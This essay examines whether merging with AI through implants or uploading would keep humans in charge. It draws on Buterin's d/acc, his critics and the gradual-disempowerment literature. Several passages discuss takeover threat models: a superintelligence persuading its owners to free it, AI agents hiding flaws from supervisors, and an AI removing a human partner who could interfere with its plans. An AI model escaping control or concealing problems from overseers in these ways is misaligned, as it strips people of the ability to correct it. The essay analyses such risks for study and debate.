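# Would merging with AI preserve what human primacy was meant to protect?

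## Human primacy, d/acc and what merging with AI would mean

Merging with AI is the proposal that people keep pace with very capable machines by joining with them, through brain implants, changes to the brain's biology or, at the extreme, running human minds on computers. It is part of defensive accelerationism (d/acc), a programme for steering technology. Vitalik Buterin (2023) set out d/acc in *My techno-optimism*, hoping that humans rather than machines would continue to decide the future.

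It is hard to say whether merging would serve that hope, even in a simple case. Suppose a woman has an implant that connects her brain to an AI system, and she is wondering whether to change careers. The AI ranks her options and works out a plan before she finishes the thought. The plan feels much like her own idea, and she approves it. Has a human stayed in charge? Nothing happened without her consent, and the plan serves her own wishes. But she might have approved almost anything the system produced, and very little of the planning happened in her head.

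The answer depends partly on how brains and devices work, and partly on why people wanted humans in charge. "Human primacy" here means that humans, not AI systems, make the decisions that shape the future. Buterin writes instead of humans keeping "meaningful agency over the world".

### Why AI is the exception

Buterin created Ethereum, the second most valuable blockchain (a shared ledger that no single party controls), when he was 19. Fortune (2023) reported that by late 2023 his influence reached well beyond cryptocurrency. His essay was a reply to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had published a "techno-optimist manifesto" a month earlier. Buterin shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm. Life expectancy rose so steeply over the past century that both world wars look like dips in the curve, and he thinks delaying technology by even a decade does great harm. But he disagrees with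 Andreessen about direction, because he doubts that the pursuit of profit alone will select the good technologies. The ozone layer, for example, is recovering because governments agreed to act.

The "d" in d/acc stands for defence, decentralisation, democracy and differential. Some technologies make it easier to attack people, and others make it easier to protect them. Buterin wants builders to speed up the protective ones, above all those that need no powerful central authority. Clean indoor air and fast vaccines limit a pandemic without lockdowns, and good computer security reduces the need to hunt down every hacker. He also expects a political benefit. Switzerland could keep its government decentralised partly because its mountains made it hard to invade, and defensive technology might make the same kind of government possible elsewhere.

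Sorting technologies this way is hard. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, a sympathetic critique, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) points out that many nuclear powers describe their weapons as defensive, and that a country can kill people by withholding a vaccine. The principle predates d/acc. Nielsen traces "differential technology development", the source of one of the four d's, to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

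Buterin treats AI separately because he doubts that it belongs with inventions like the printing press and the aeroplane, which people feared but where the fears proved wrong on balance. He thinks AI may be a new kind of mind on its way to overtaking ours, which would make it a much rarer kind of event, like humans surpassing monkeys. In a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he framed the question as whether AI is "the next big tool" or "the alternative to man".

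Buterin worries about AI that is both superintelligent and autonomous. A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task, and an autonomous AI plans and acts without a human as part of it. An AI with both traits creates a successor problem, because a more capable kind of mind might displace humans and not carry on what they valued. Defensive technologies such as air filters and secure phones do nothing about that. Buterin concedes this when, after a long list of such technologies, he calls superintelligence the "big elephant in the room".

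### Four things worth protecting

Buterin gives several reasons to fear autonomous superintelligence and one reason to care about humanity's future at all. They can be grouped as four goods: survival, agency, dispersed power and moral effort. This grouping is an interpretation of his essay, not Buterin's own, but it is useful because a future could preserve one of these goods and lose another.

Survival is the most obvious thing human primacy was meant to protect. Gathering resources and protecting itself would help an AI achieve almost any goal, and humans both occupy resources and pose a threat. A nuclear war or an engineered plague would probably leave some survivors, but Buterin argues that a hostile superintelligence might leave none, even on Mars. He cites a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers put the chance of AI killing everyone at 5–10% on average. His own estimate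 of the chance of a terrible outcome was around 10% in 2023. A year later, he told 80,000 Hours that it had fallen to 8 or 9% because progress had felt slower than expected. That reason looks weaker now. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) contrasts the chatbots of 2024 with the AI that proved the Riemann hypothesis in 2026.

Buterin's case for agency starts from a future in which everyone lives. He asked people for a depiction of a world with superintelligence that they would want to live in, and the most common answer was the Culture, the civilisation in Iain Banks's novels. Its humans are healthy, comfortable and free to live for centuries, while friendly AIs called Minds run everything. Buterin objects that the humans are pets. He also doubts that the *Star Trek* arrangement, in which unenhanced people give orders to brilliant computers, would last. Civilisations that let the machines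 decide would outcompete those that insisted on human control, and the machines might persuade people to free them anyway. He asks the reader to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old, and guesses that, given enough time, the reader could persuade the child to sign a release.

This argument has weak spots. Nielsen observes that chess computers are far better than human players but have not taken over the world championship, even though chess is fiercely competitive. This is a fair caveat but probably a narrow one, since the championship's rules exclude engines, and war and commerce have no comparable rules. He also doubts that people have as much agency to lose as Buterin supposes, given how far large organisations and economic forces already steer them. Wiblin raised a deeper doubt when he told Buterin that he had enjoyed his childhood, when adults he did not understand kept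 him safe, and could imagine enjoying something like it again. Buterin answered that many people rich enough to retire keep working, which suggests that they want to matter as well as to be comfortable, though he accepted that this varies from person to person. So the agency Buterin values is a share in important decisions, which pleasant treatment does not provide.

The case for dispersing power rests on fear of other humans as much as fear of machines. In the words of a Chinese proverb, the sky is high and the emperor is far away. Even a despot has limited attention and must work through subordinates, so some part of the empire stays free. Buterin fears that AI removes those limits. With automated surveillance, a five-person board could hold down a whole country, and a robot army would have no soldiers who might refuse an order. A regime with those tools might never fall. All of this could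 happen even if every AI obeyed its operators.

He also reports nine small online polls in which a majority always preferred delaying advanced AI by ten years to letting any single group monopolise it. Nielsen reasonably discounts these because followers of a cryptocurrency founder are unlikely to favour central control. Buterin has remained concerned about such control since 2023. In November 2026 he attacked a plan for safety-minded companies to race ahead, pause just before superintelligence, make their system safe and release it shortly before less careful rivals catch up. The essayist Scott Alexander wants to keep that plan open as an option. Buterin thinks that, however well-meaning its proponents, it would let a few people make a decision that belongs to everyone. He argued instead, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), for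 wider defensive capacity and broader access to open-weight AI, meaning models anyone can download.

Moral effort is the human attempt, often a poor one, to care about the good and act on it. Buterin ends his essay by calling humans "the brightest star" because nothing else known to us makes that attempt. Cats don't stop hunting mice for moral reasons, and the Sun, which will make the Earth too hot for life in about a billion years, can't care about what it destroys. The other three goods mostly benefit the people who have them, whereas moral effort gives a reason for humans to exist that goes beyond their own benefit. Because it is something humans do and not part of their anatomy, it leaves open whether a heavily altered human, or a machine, could do it as well. Nielsen expects several kinds of posthuman to emerge, a "plurality of posthumanities", and suggests that they might make a brighter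 star.

It is quite easy to keep some of the four while losing others. The Culture keeps its people alive but takes away their agency. A stable balance among many superintelligent AIs would disperse power, but Buterin points out that humans would still be pets in it. A dictator with an excellent implant and a robot police force would preserve human agency in a sense, but only his own. The loss of moral effort is the hardest to picture. When Buterin and Wiblin discussed *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson's book about a society of minds running on computers, Buterin took seriously the fear that competition there would gradually favour less and less conscious minds. Something descended from humans would survive in that world, but perhaps nobody would be left to care about anything.

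### The ladder of merging

Augmentation is any lasting increase in a person's mental powers, whether it comes from a device, from biology or from close coupling to AI. Merging is the extreme case, in which a person and an AI system are so tightly joined that they think and act as one unit. Buterin describes a path from mild augmentation to full merging, in this order:

1. Interactive AI tools. Most image generators take one instruction and do the rest. Buterin prefers something closer to an AI version of Photoshop, where the artist and the program revise a picture together, round after round.
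2. Brain-computer interfaces, or BCIs, which are devices that read signals from the brain, write signals into it, or both. A person with a good one could look up a fact or test a plan without touching a keyboard, and Buterin expects the delay in each exchange to fall from seconds to milliseconds.
3. Biological enhancement, which improves the brain directly. He names no particular method; a gene therapy that permanently strengthened memory would be an example.
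4. Uploading, which means running a copy or continuation of a person's mind on a computer. Buterin notes that staying safe would then be a matter of keeping backups.

The steps toward merging may be small. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin put eye tracking, ear tracking and "a bit of brain scanning" between the keyboard and the implant. Someone could take many of these steps without ever feeling that they were deciding to merge. But the steps differ greatly in other ways. An artist can close the program and pick up a pencil, while Buterin lists irreversibility among the common worries about the later steps. Biological enhancement alone involves no AI, so it would not be merging, though it might help with the successor problem by making humans cleverer.

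### Reading from the brain and writing to it

Buterin says of the dangers of brain-computer interfaces that "we are talking about literally reading and writing to people's minds". Reading and writing are separate technical tasks that raise different problems.

The read channel carries signals from brain to machine. Electrodes pick up the electrical activity of nerve cells, and software uses the pattern to estimate what the person is trying to do, such as move a cursor left. The write channel carries signals from machine to brain. The device stimulates nerve tissue so that the person perceives, feels or does something. The familiar cochlear implant does a more modest version of this by turning sound into electrical pulses on the auditory nerve, which lets the wearer hear.

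If the woman choosing a career had only a read channel, the AI would learn what she wanted without her typing it, and perhaps learn things she would rather have kept private. But its plan would still reach her on a screen or through an earpiece, so she could look away, sleep on it, or show it to a friend who might disagree. If she also had a write channel, and it were precise enough, the plan could arrive as a hunch, or just as a feeling that one option is attractive, and she might be unable to tell which parts of the thought began with her. Advertisements and conversations also change what people want, so the difference is one of degree, but she would at least know that a plan on a screen came from outside her.

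Writing to the brain can therefore affect what a person wants as well as what she knows. Value drift is a change in what a mind wants that its earlier self did not choose and would not have approved. Suppose she gets the implant so that she can work faster, and a year later she has lost interest in her friends. If she thinks this over, well informed and under no pressure, and stands by her new priorities, the change has her reflective endorsement. But by then the implant has already altered the mind that endorses the change.

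A cautious person might accept the read channel and refuse the write channel, but she would lose much of what makes merging attractive. A loop that runs in milliseconds needs fast communication in both directions, and eyes and ears are too slow to carry the signals going to the brain. An uploaded mind wouldn't have this choice, because it is data on a computer, and whoever runs the computer could in principle inspect all of it and change any of it.

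### The answers people give

By late 2026 much of the argument about who should decide the future had come to centre on "handoverism", which Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines as the belief that humanity should hand control to an all-powerful AI. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had just rejected the idea. Merging is one of several rival answers:

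- Merging keeps humans in charge, Buterin argues, because some superintelligence is going to run the world and it had better be a human one.
- Wiblin suspects that merging is a false hope, since the competition that pushes people to adopt AI would also push them to drop the slow human part.
- Nielsen thinks control will drift to whoever makes the tools, even when the tools are open source, and that closer dependence on technology makes this worse.
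- The only alternative to handover that is not at least as doomed, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, is not to build superintelligence at all.
- Yielding control to a benevolent AI counts as one of the better outcomes for many people in San Francisco, reports Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, who objects that it leaves little room for human self-determination.
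- Replacement might even be a success, on a common reading of an October 2026 post by Elon Musk, which Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, quotes with alarm and which casts humanity as a "biological bootloader", the small program that starts up a larger one.

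## The case that merging keeps humans in charge

Buterin reaches merging by elimination. He goes through the other ways that superintelligence might turn out, finds each of them either dreadful or unstable, and is left with the idea that humans should become superintelligent themselves. He never sets the reasoning out formally, but it comes to roughly this:

1. Unless a world government can find and stop every small group working on AI, someone will eventually build superintelligence.
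2. Humans working with hand-held tools, however many of them cooperate, cannot hold their own against a mind that thinks a thousand times faster.
3. If autonomous AIs run the world, humans are pets, even when the AIs are kind.
4. If humans give orders to far smarter machines, the arrangement will not last.
5. So humans keep their agency only if the superintelligence is human, and the way to get there is to merge.

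### How the premises fit together

The word "eventually" matters a lot in the first premise. Buterin expects the computing needed for superintelligence to come within reach of more and more people, though he isn't predicting that a hobbyist will build it next year. He told 80,000 Hours that, given unlimited time, even a laptop would be enough. Some later evidence points the same way. SB-1047, a 2024 Californian bill, would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Buterin (2025) noted in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* that by the following January, the developers of DeepSeek v3 had trained a strong model for about $6 million.

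Buterin gives two reasons why people would fail if they tried to stay in command of a superintelligence. The first is persuasion, which he illustrates by comparing them to an eight-year-old slave owner. He admits he hasn't tested this. The comparison also assumes that the slave wants to be free. An AI that wanted only what its owner wanted would not try to get free, but Buterin thinks nobody knows how to give an AI a goal like that and ensure the goal persists in unexpected situations.

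The other reason is competition, which is harder to escape because it applies even to a perfectly loyal AI. A starship captain who insists on approving every manoeuvre decides more slowly than the ship's computer and with less information. She also needs corridors, heating and artificial gravity, which a rival fleet without crews can leave out. This is a problem for merging too, because a merged captain still has a slow biological part. Wiblin made this objection by comparing her to an aeroplane built around a bird.

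Buterin objects to letting kind machines take over, as the Minds do in the Culture novels. He quotes the writer Gavin Leech on how people there might try to live dangerously. A climber can order the Mind not to catch her if she falls, or delete the backups of her own mind so that she is really at risk. But even then, she is in danger only because the Mind agrees not to step in.

Some people who worry about AI want one international body to build it while everyone else holds back. Buterin expects such a body to turn into a world government, and he doubts that people would trust anyone to run it. Opponents of that plan often prefer "polytheistic AI", in which many countries and companies own AIs of similar strength and keep one another in check. He thinks this balance would leave humans as pets and would probably collapse.

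He explained why to 80,000 Hours using growth curves. If every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between the leader and the rest never changes. If that rate rises as AIs get better at improving themselves, the ratio grows. Suppose an AI with ability *x* improves at a rate of 0.01*x*² a year. If one AI starts at 11 and its rival at 10, after nine years the leader will have reached 1,100 and the rival 100.

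Experience with Ethereum made Buterin even more doubtful. The share of the network running on one dominant program fell from above 70% to below 45%, but only because people worked to reduce it, and he sees no force that could restore the balance among AIs stronger than humans. However, the arithmetic also applies to AIs merged with humans. The first people to merge might pull away from everyone else in the same way.

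The argument depends most on the claim that someone will build superintelligence, because the rest of it describes what happens once superintelligence exists. If humanity could decline to build it, ordinary people would go on making the decisions, and merging would be one more enhancement to accept or refuse on its merits. Buterin says that stopping the small groups would take a government able to detect all of them, which is the kind of concentrated power that d/acc exists to avoid. So his claim is partly a prediction and partly a judgment that prevention would concentrate too much power. Someone who feared extinction far more than surveillance could agree with him about what prevention requires and still choose it.

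The argument has a further gap, because ruling out the alternatives doesn't show that merging works. If people can't merge in time, or if merged minds can't compete or aren't human in any way that matters, then by the argument's own premises humanity has no good option.

### Lions and sheep

Buterin gave 80,000 Hours a shorter version of the case. He argued that human ability rises slowly while AI ability rises quickly and keeps accelerating, so at some point AI pulls far ahead. Even if the AIs don't kill everyone and no totalitarian government takes hold, individual people would have almost no say in the future. The only remaining question, in his view, was whether the superintelligence in charge would be AI or human.

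He told Wiblin that he could be "totally wrong" about how to reach a human superintelligence and that people should probably explore ten approaches at once. He was surer of the goal, because it was the only outcome he could see that avoided extinction, tyranny and life as a pet.

Wiblin challenged the last of these by fondly recalling his protected childhood, which suggests that life as a pet might be pleasant. Buterin replied that many people would rather live harshly as a lion than peacefully as a sheep, and cited rich people who keep working as evidence.

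Wiblin pointed out that this is a thin sample. Ambitious people fill the news because they do newsworthy things, while people who are happy at home with their families rarely appear in it. He suspected there were many of them and suggested looking at polls. But he also thought the case for merging might still hold, because even a minority of lions would be enough to pursue it, and Buterin agreed.

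The argument would survive in a weaker form. If most people are lions, merging protects something that most people want. If only a few are, it protects the agency of those few, and everyone else still lives under minds far above their own, even if those minds are now partly human. Buterin's best point here was that someone who is content with a quiet life now, when a bigger one is at least possible, might feel differently on learning that nothing they did could ever matter again. He didn't claim to know whether they would, and polls could only partly settle the question because no one has lived in that situation.

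### Safer plans and something to build

The main attraction of merging is that people keep their agency, but Buterin thinks merging might also make AI safer. An AI that receives a goal and works out the whole plan alone has many chances to depart from what people wanted. If humans respond at each step, developers have less reason to hand the high-level planning to the machine. He points to a proposal, the Open Agency Architecture, which would split an AI into separate parts for interpreting information, making plans and carrying them out, with feedback from a variety of people in between. A reviewer could then catch, for example, a plan to raise a hospital's survival rate by turning away the sickest patients.

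This seems a good reason to keep people involved, but a weaker reason to use implants. The reviewer can do her job on a screen in an afternoon. An implant is meant to work in milliseconds, and it isn't clear that anyone can judge a hospital's admissions policy that quickly.

He accepts that augmentation has dangers. It is irreversible, it allows minds to be read and written to, and it may give powerful people further advantages. He replies that all these problems are worse with superintelligent AIs that operate independently of humans. He adds that the divide between enhanced and unenhanced people already exists between those who can use ChatGPT and those who can't. The comparison with independent superintelligence is fair, but it gives no reason to prefer merging to a world that has neither. This argument too therefore depends on someone building superintelligence regardless.

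Buterin also cares about what d/acc offers software developers. In 2023 the AI safety movement mostly told them to stop. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, paid poorly by comparison. Merging gives them products to build and sell. He told 80,000 Hours that even if the shift toward merging failed, people working on it would probably do less harm than people racing to build a "silicon god".

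Buterin also saw a political benefit. He observed that AI developers rarely believe their own work is evil but easily believe it of a rival's. If brain-computer interfaces attracted billions of dollars and the backing of several governments, a new group of people would have a motive to argue that AI separate from humans is the bad kind. Buterin hopes to put this bias to good use, but it would also make implant companies poor judges of implants.

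By January 2025, Buterin had tied merging more closely to the rest of d/acc. He again described a gradual path from tools to implants, which he said was not his own idea, and added virtual reality and electromyography (which detects the electrical signals of muscles) as steps. He also valued brain-computer interfaces as a way for people to convey their thoughts and intentions to one another more precisely.

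He suggested that the law could push in the same direction by making users liable for harm their AI causes. Users who might have to pay damages will prefer an AI that keeps responding to instructions, which he likened to a mechanical suit for the mind, over one that acts like an independent form of life. He conceded that liability would do little about armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of a superintelligence catastrophe. This exception is serious because civilian users' preference for responsive AI won't matter much if a general's autonomous system decides faster than a merged human can.

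### *Phase Lock* and the bandwidth problem

The French technologist Saturnin Pugnet makes the fullest recent version of the case in *Phase Lock* (2026), a twenty-five-chapter manifesto published in October. He starts from what he calls the bandwidth problem. AI is improving faster than people's ability to direct and understand it, and people still steer it with keyboards, screens and clicks. Someone supervising a team of AI agents might receive more code in an hour than she could read in a week, and reply with a few typed sentences.

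Elon Musk made a similar argument much earlier, at the World Government Summit in Dubai in February 2017. He predicted a closer merger of biological and digital intelligence and said the main limit was the speed of the connection, especially for output from the brain. He also co-founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants.

Pugnet sees two ways to keep AI in line with human wishes. "Alignment-by-control" constrains the machine from outside, as monitoring and off switches do. "Alignment-by-integration" connects human values and intentions directly to the machine. He thinks control can work for the next few years but only integration will last. This gives humanity a brief period, the "Phase Lock Window", to settle the terms of its integration with AI. After that, on his account, AI will be too powerful to steer and humans will be permanently out of the loop.

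Brain-computer interfaces are supposed to help in three ways. The brain could serve as a blueprint for designing an aligned intelligence. Brain recordings could train AI on what people intend and value, so that it would no longer have to infer this from what they write and make. And a faster connection would let people direct AI more fully, and might eventually expand the mind's capacity.

Only the last of these is a case for merging. An AI modeled on the brain, or trained on recordings from thousands of volunteers, could still be autonomous. It might understand human wishes unusually well and treat people kindly as a result, which would be good for survival. But the same is true of the Minds in the Culture, and Buterin objects to the Culture even though its Minds understand people.

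A faster connection bears on agency, but it doesn't remove the need for control. An AI can learn more through it about what a person wants, but won't necessarily act on that knowledge. If the supervisor's implant sent every doubt she had about the code straight to her agents, they would know exactly what worried her. Whether they fixed the problem or hid it better would still depend on their goals, which alignment-by-control was meant to address. So integration seems to supplement control more than replace it.

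The term "phase lock" in Pugnet's title comes from physics and electronics, where an oscillator matches its rhythm to an external force, or a circuit follows a master reference so that it doesn't drift. In both, one side sets the rhythm and the other follows. Pugnet wants human values to be the reference, but if a slow human mind is tightly coupled to a fast AI, the AI could just as easily become the reference.

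Pugnet differs most from Buterin in setting a deadline, whereas Buterin describes merging as a slow progression from keyboards to implants. The deadline makes the case more urgent but also more fragile, because it depends on how long control lasts. If control fails within a few years, implants adequate for merging may not exist by then. Wiblin raised this problem with Buterin in 2024. He expected that dangerous AI might arrive in five or ten years and that the interfaces would take longer. If control lasts for decades, people don't need to rush.

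Urgency also tends to help people raise money. The Foresight Institute's profile *Saturnin Pugnet* describes him as a deep-tech venture capitalist and a founding member of Worldcoin, the cryptocurrency and identity project now called World. PipeSeed's investor database entry, *Saturnin Pugnet*, lists neurotechnology among his interests, but none of the ten deals it shows, the latest from February 2025, is with a maker of brain-computer interfaces. His work as an investor is a reason to treat his timetable with some caution, though not to dismiss his argument.

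### Could the world wait instead?

If people can hold superintelligence back, nobody has to merge to stay in charge. Buterin has suggested ways of holding it back. In seven of his nine polls, respondents preferred delay to monopoly by at least two to one, so he wondered whether an outright ban on extremely advanced AI research, perhaps with an exception for medicine, might be more popular than licensing a few companies. A ban that worked would remove the first premise of his argument.

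Buterin went further in January 2025, in reply to what he considered the best criticism of d/acc. People in AI safety had told him that defensive technology would be a fine plan with 50 years to spare, but that general AI might be three years away and superintelligence three years after that. He admitted that his earlier essay had offered little for such a case beyond a vague call not to build risky forms of superintelligence. So he asked what he would support if the danger were very high and the time as short as five years.

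One of his answers, quoted by Windows Central, was being able to cut the world's available computing power by about 90–99% for one to two years "at a critical period". The authorities might register AI hardware and verify its location, and manufacturers would fit industrial-scale machines with a trusted chip that could stop them from running. He argued that a year in "wartime mode" could achieve as much as a century of complacency.

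A critic called the pause naive, saying it would require military enforcement that would never happen. According to Coinlive, Buterin agreed that the task was daunting but replied that almost every proposal for dealing with powerful AI is difficult in some way. That is a reasonable defence of the pause, but it also slightly weakens the case for merging, because wiring human brains to superintelligent machines would be difficult too.

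The pause suggests that for now the world could hold off superintelligence without a government that watches everyone, because the most dangerous work needs large amounts of hardware that inspectors can find. If so, humans don't have to merge with AI yet, and how long that remains true depends on how long the hardware stays easy to count. The pause doesn't contradict the claim that someone will eventually build superintelligence, since it would last two years at most and targets industrial machines, not a few people with laptops.

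Buterin argues that stagnation is unstable in any world that isn't totalitarian, because whoever cheats most cleverly gets ahead. He grants that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have worked so far, but says that such strategies can't work indefinitely. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he said AI would be harder to restrict because it lacks the bright line that nuclear weapons allowed for. Countries could accept quite intrusive nuclear inspections because inspectors looked for one thing and nothing else, and nobody has found an equivalent for AI. Counting chips may come closest, but it will probably become less effective over time, mainly because training costs are falling.

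Even so, "not indefinitely" could mean a long time. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970. An AI delay that long would give people two generations to find out whether implants work, what they do to their users and whether anyone still wants them. Buterin has a good reply: a delay only gives people time, and they should know what they want to use it for. Merging is one of his answers. On this view, the pause and the merger are parts of the same plan, and its weakness is that the pause would last one or two years while the technology may need decades.

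His latest essay, the reply to Scott Alexander of 28 November 2026, is about who should be building superintelligence in the meantime. Buterin says he has only medium confidence in his views and thinks anyone more certain about where things are heading is "totally crazy". He describes two schools of thought. People in the first expect AI to be a revolution on the scale of industrialisation that won't replace everything humans do, so they will naturally want all of humanity to share it. People in the second think AI able to destroy the world may be less than three years away, so they will naturally ask why companies that believe the same are still building it at full speed.

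Alexander had been arguing against "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA). This is the idea that people who think their own AI company is recklessly building something that could end the world should leave at once and explain their fears to governments and the media. Buterin disagrees with Alexander and applies a test like the Golden Rule, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. He argues that a plan for the good companies to race ahead fails this test because every group thinks it is the good one. He considers the plan functionally the same as the cruder one of racing for national dominance.

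This is consistent with his refusal in 2023 to accept a monopoly for the sake of safety. It fits less well with a strong reading of his first premise. If someone will build superintelligence soon whatever anyone does, an engineer who resigns mostly leaves the work to a colleague. Resigning and warning governments makes more sense if the builders are still few and visible enough for public pressure to slow them down.

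## The case that merging only delays replacement

Even if implants arrive in time and work well, humans could still lose their place if someone builds superintelligence despite the public pressure. The AI half of a merged mind might need the human half less and less, until whoever ran the system had a good reason to leave the human half out. A more capable mind would then still displace humans, but from inside systems that had started out partly human.

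Wiblin raised this worry with Buterin in the 80,000 Hours interview. In his analogy, engineers who want to get from New York to London as fast as possible could build a pure machine, or they could build one around a bird and try to have the bird do some of the flying. The bird can't contribute anything useful at that speed, so it only slows the aircraft down. Wiblin thinks the brain would be in the same position, because it is a "legacy piece of technology" that hardly changes and did not evolve to plug into a computer. An AI without a brain attached could think faster and reprogram itself more freely.

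Wiblin's objection to merging uses Buterin's own argument from competition. A company that merges its staff with AI to keep up with its rivals will later have the same reason to let the staff go.

### What the bird still knows

Buterin replied that flight is unusually easy to specify. It is close to a maths problem, and he thought programming olympiad contestants could make progress on it while knowing almost nothing about society. He considered intelligence different because success in the world often depends on playing political games. He cited Robin Hanson's theory that human intelligence evolved mainly for this purpose, as our ancestors learned to deceive one another, detect deception and even deceive themselves. People are therefore already well adapted to complicated social life. He added that AI developers are "definitely building an aeroplane around a bird", since they train their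 models on terabytes of text and video that people produced. Wiblin allowed that intelligence could be an exception.

Engineers needed human data to make AI, but this helps Buterin's argument less than it seems to, because the AI doesn't necessarily need a human while it runs. It would still lack whatever people never wrote down or filmed, such as a diplomat's sense that the other side is about to walk out. But a brain implant would be an excellent way to collect that knowledge, which is why Pugnet wants to train AI on brain recordings. The better the connection, the sooner the AI could learn to work without the person.

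Humans' social skills are harder to replace, though perhaps not for long. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude. In some, people asked for word-for-word romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, and Claude supplied the emojis and told them how many hours to wait before replying. This doesn't prove that Claude was better at courtship. People who ask for scripts may be the ones who find it hardest, and some users regretted sending Claude's drafts. But it is hard to think of a more social task, and some people are already delegating it to AI.

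Humans might also stay useful because other humans insist on dealing with them. Voters may refuse to elect a machine, and a grieving family may want a human doctor to explain what happened. That would protect some jobs as long as the customers and voters are people. Buterin said that even if humans have something to contribute in the short term, the question is what competition would do afterwards.

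### How the human part shrinks

A freight broker who merged with an AI to match cargoes with ships might at first have it search for vessels and draft prices. She would correct it constantly because she knows which captains cut corners. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, niplav describes how the AI limits what such a pair can do while it is worse than the human at the task, but the human becomes the limit once the AI is better at most of the skills involved.

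So the AI learns the captains' records and takes over the haggling, and the broker approves each deal, rarely changing anything. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), Tony Bader, an executive at Innovative Solutions, describes the same arrangement in ordinary offices. A recruiter approves a shortlist that an AI has drawn up, and on paper she is in charge. But the system has already chosen which candidates deserve her attention and which one she sees first.

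By now the broker's approval is the slowest step in every deal. A rival firm lets its AI sign small contracts without approval, finds that little goes wrong, and extends this to large ones. The firm starts to get the best ships. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect this to happen across the economy. They expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that give it up, in some cases until they can't compete at all. The broker's employer can copy the rival or go out of business. Either way, her part in the work ends, although nobody set out to replace her.

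Meanwhile, she may also get worse at judging what she approves. Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argues that long use of AI systems weakens the mental skills people need to oversee them, and that the design of current AI agents makes good oversight even harder. By the time her employer asks whether her approval adds anything, it may not, partly because years of approving the AI's work have left her less able to judge it.

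A supporter of merging could object that brains already contain a lasting arrangement of this kind. In the writer Tim Urban's account, which niplav quotes, Elon Musk expects an AI layer to feel like part of the self, as the limbic system (an older part of the brain involved in appetite and emotion) does now. Hungry people say "I'm hungry" rather than that their limbic system is hungry. The limbic system survived alongside the more intelligent cortex, so perhaps the cortex would survive alongside a still more intelligent AI layer. niplav thinks the comparison is imperfect, because an AI might be a smarter planner than the cortex, with goals of its own, and the limbic system is not. Another difference is that no cortex has ever had to compete with a rival that ran without a limbic system, while the broker's AI has rivals that run without a human.

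niplav adds that an AI whose goals differ from its human partner's would have a motive to remove her, since she could interfere with its plans. But the broker loses her place even if her AI is perfectly loyal.

### The arithmetic of the bottleneck

A simple formula gives a sense of how large the competitive gap could be. Suppose a share *p* of a job must pass through the human and a machine does the rest *s* times as fast as she could. Compared with the human working alone, the merged pair is faster by this factor:

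speed-up = 1 / (*p* + (1 − *p*)/*s*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors when part of it can't be split up. The illustrative figures below assume that a job takes a person 1,000 hours and that a machine works 1,000 times as fast.

| Share passing through the human | Human hours | Machine hours | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
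| 10% | 100 | 0.9 | about 10 times |
| 1% | 10 | 0.99 | about 91 times |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.999 | about 500 times |
| None (autonomous AI) | 0 | 1 | 1,000 times |

If a job would take the human 1,000 hours alone and a tenth of the work still passes through her, the pair takes just under 101 hours, and she accounts for 100 of them. A faster machine could save them less than an hour. Even an infinitely fast one would make the pair only ten times as fast as she was alone, while the autonomous AI gains from every improvement.

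Implants would probably speed up the human part, as intended. Suppose she spends half of her 100 hours reading and typing, and an implant eliminates that time. The pair becomes about 20 times as fast as she was alone, and the autonomous AI's lead over the pair falls from about a hundredfold to about fiftyfold. But if AI then doubles in speed, its lead returns to about a hundredfold. niplav argues more generally that an interface multiplies human ability by some fixed amount, which further AI progress cancels. To prevent this, implants would have to keep improving as fast as AI does. But once the typing is gone, she spends most of the remaining time thinking, and a faster connection doesn't shorten that. She may also have to wait while the AI translates its increasingly alien concepts into ones she can follow.

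The formula counts speed but ignores quality. The broker might justify her 100 hours by catching the one contract that would have bankrupted the firm. Experiments can measure how often human judgement improves on an AI's, but to make up for the lost speed, the advantage would have to be large or the failures very damaging. In the time the pair takes to finish ten jobs, the autonomous AI finishes about a thousand, so it could botch nineteen out of every twenty and still produce fifty good ones. That failure rate would be acceptable for designing advertisements but not for running a nuclear reactor.

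The formula also assumes that the work stops while the human thinks. In practice, she might check one job while the machine starts the next, or check only a sample. Some delays also affect the pair and the autonomous AI equally. If the job includes 500 hours of waiting for cells to grow in a dish, the pair needs about 601 hours and the autonomous AI needs 501, so the AI's speed advantage shrinks from a hundredfold to about 20%. Merged humans might therefore stay competitive much longer in biology or construction than in finance or software, although a 20% advantage would still be enough to decide many contests.

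*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the important dividing line in an economy of AI agents will be between work that can be measured and work that can't. Human judgement seems most likely to survive where nobody can measure the result. This is only partly reassuring, because a company that can't measure what its workers contribute also can't tell what it loses when it lets them go.

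### Selection among uploads

Someone who uploaded to stay relevant might still lose their work to copies of somebody else. Uploading would remove the biological bottleneck, letting a mind run as fast as its hardware allows, but it would also allow minds to be copied. In Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), as Kulveit and colleagues summarise it, the economy moves too fast for people who haven't uploaded to compete in, and competition fills it mostly with short-lived copies of a few extremely productive individuals.

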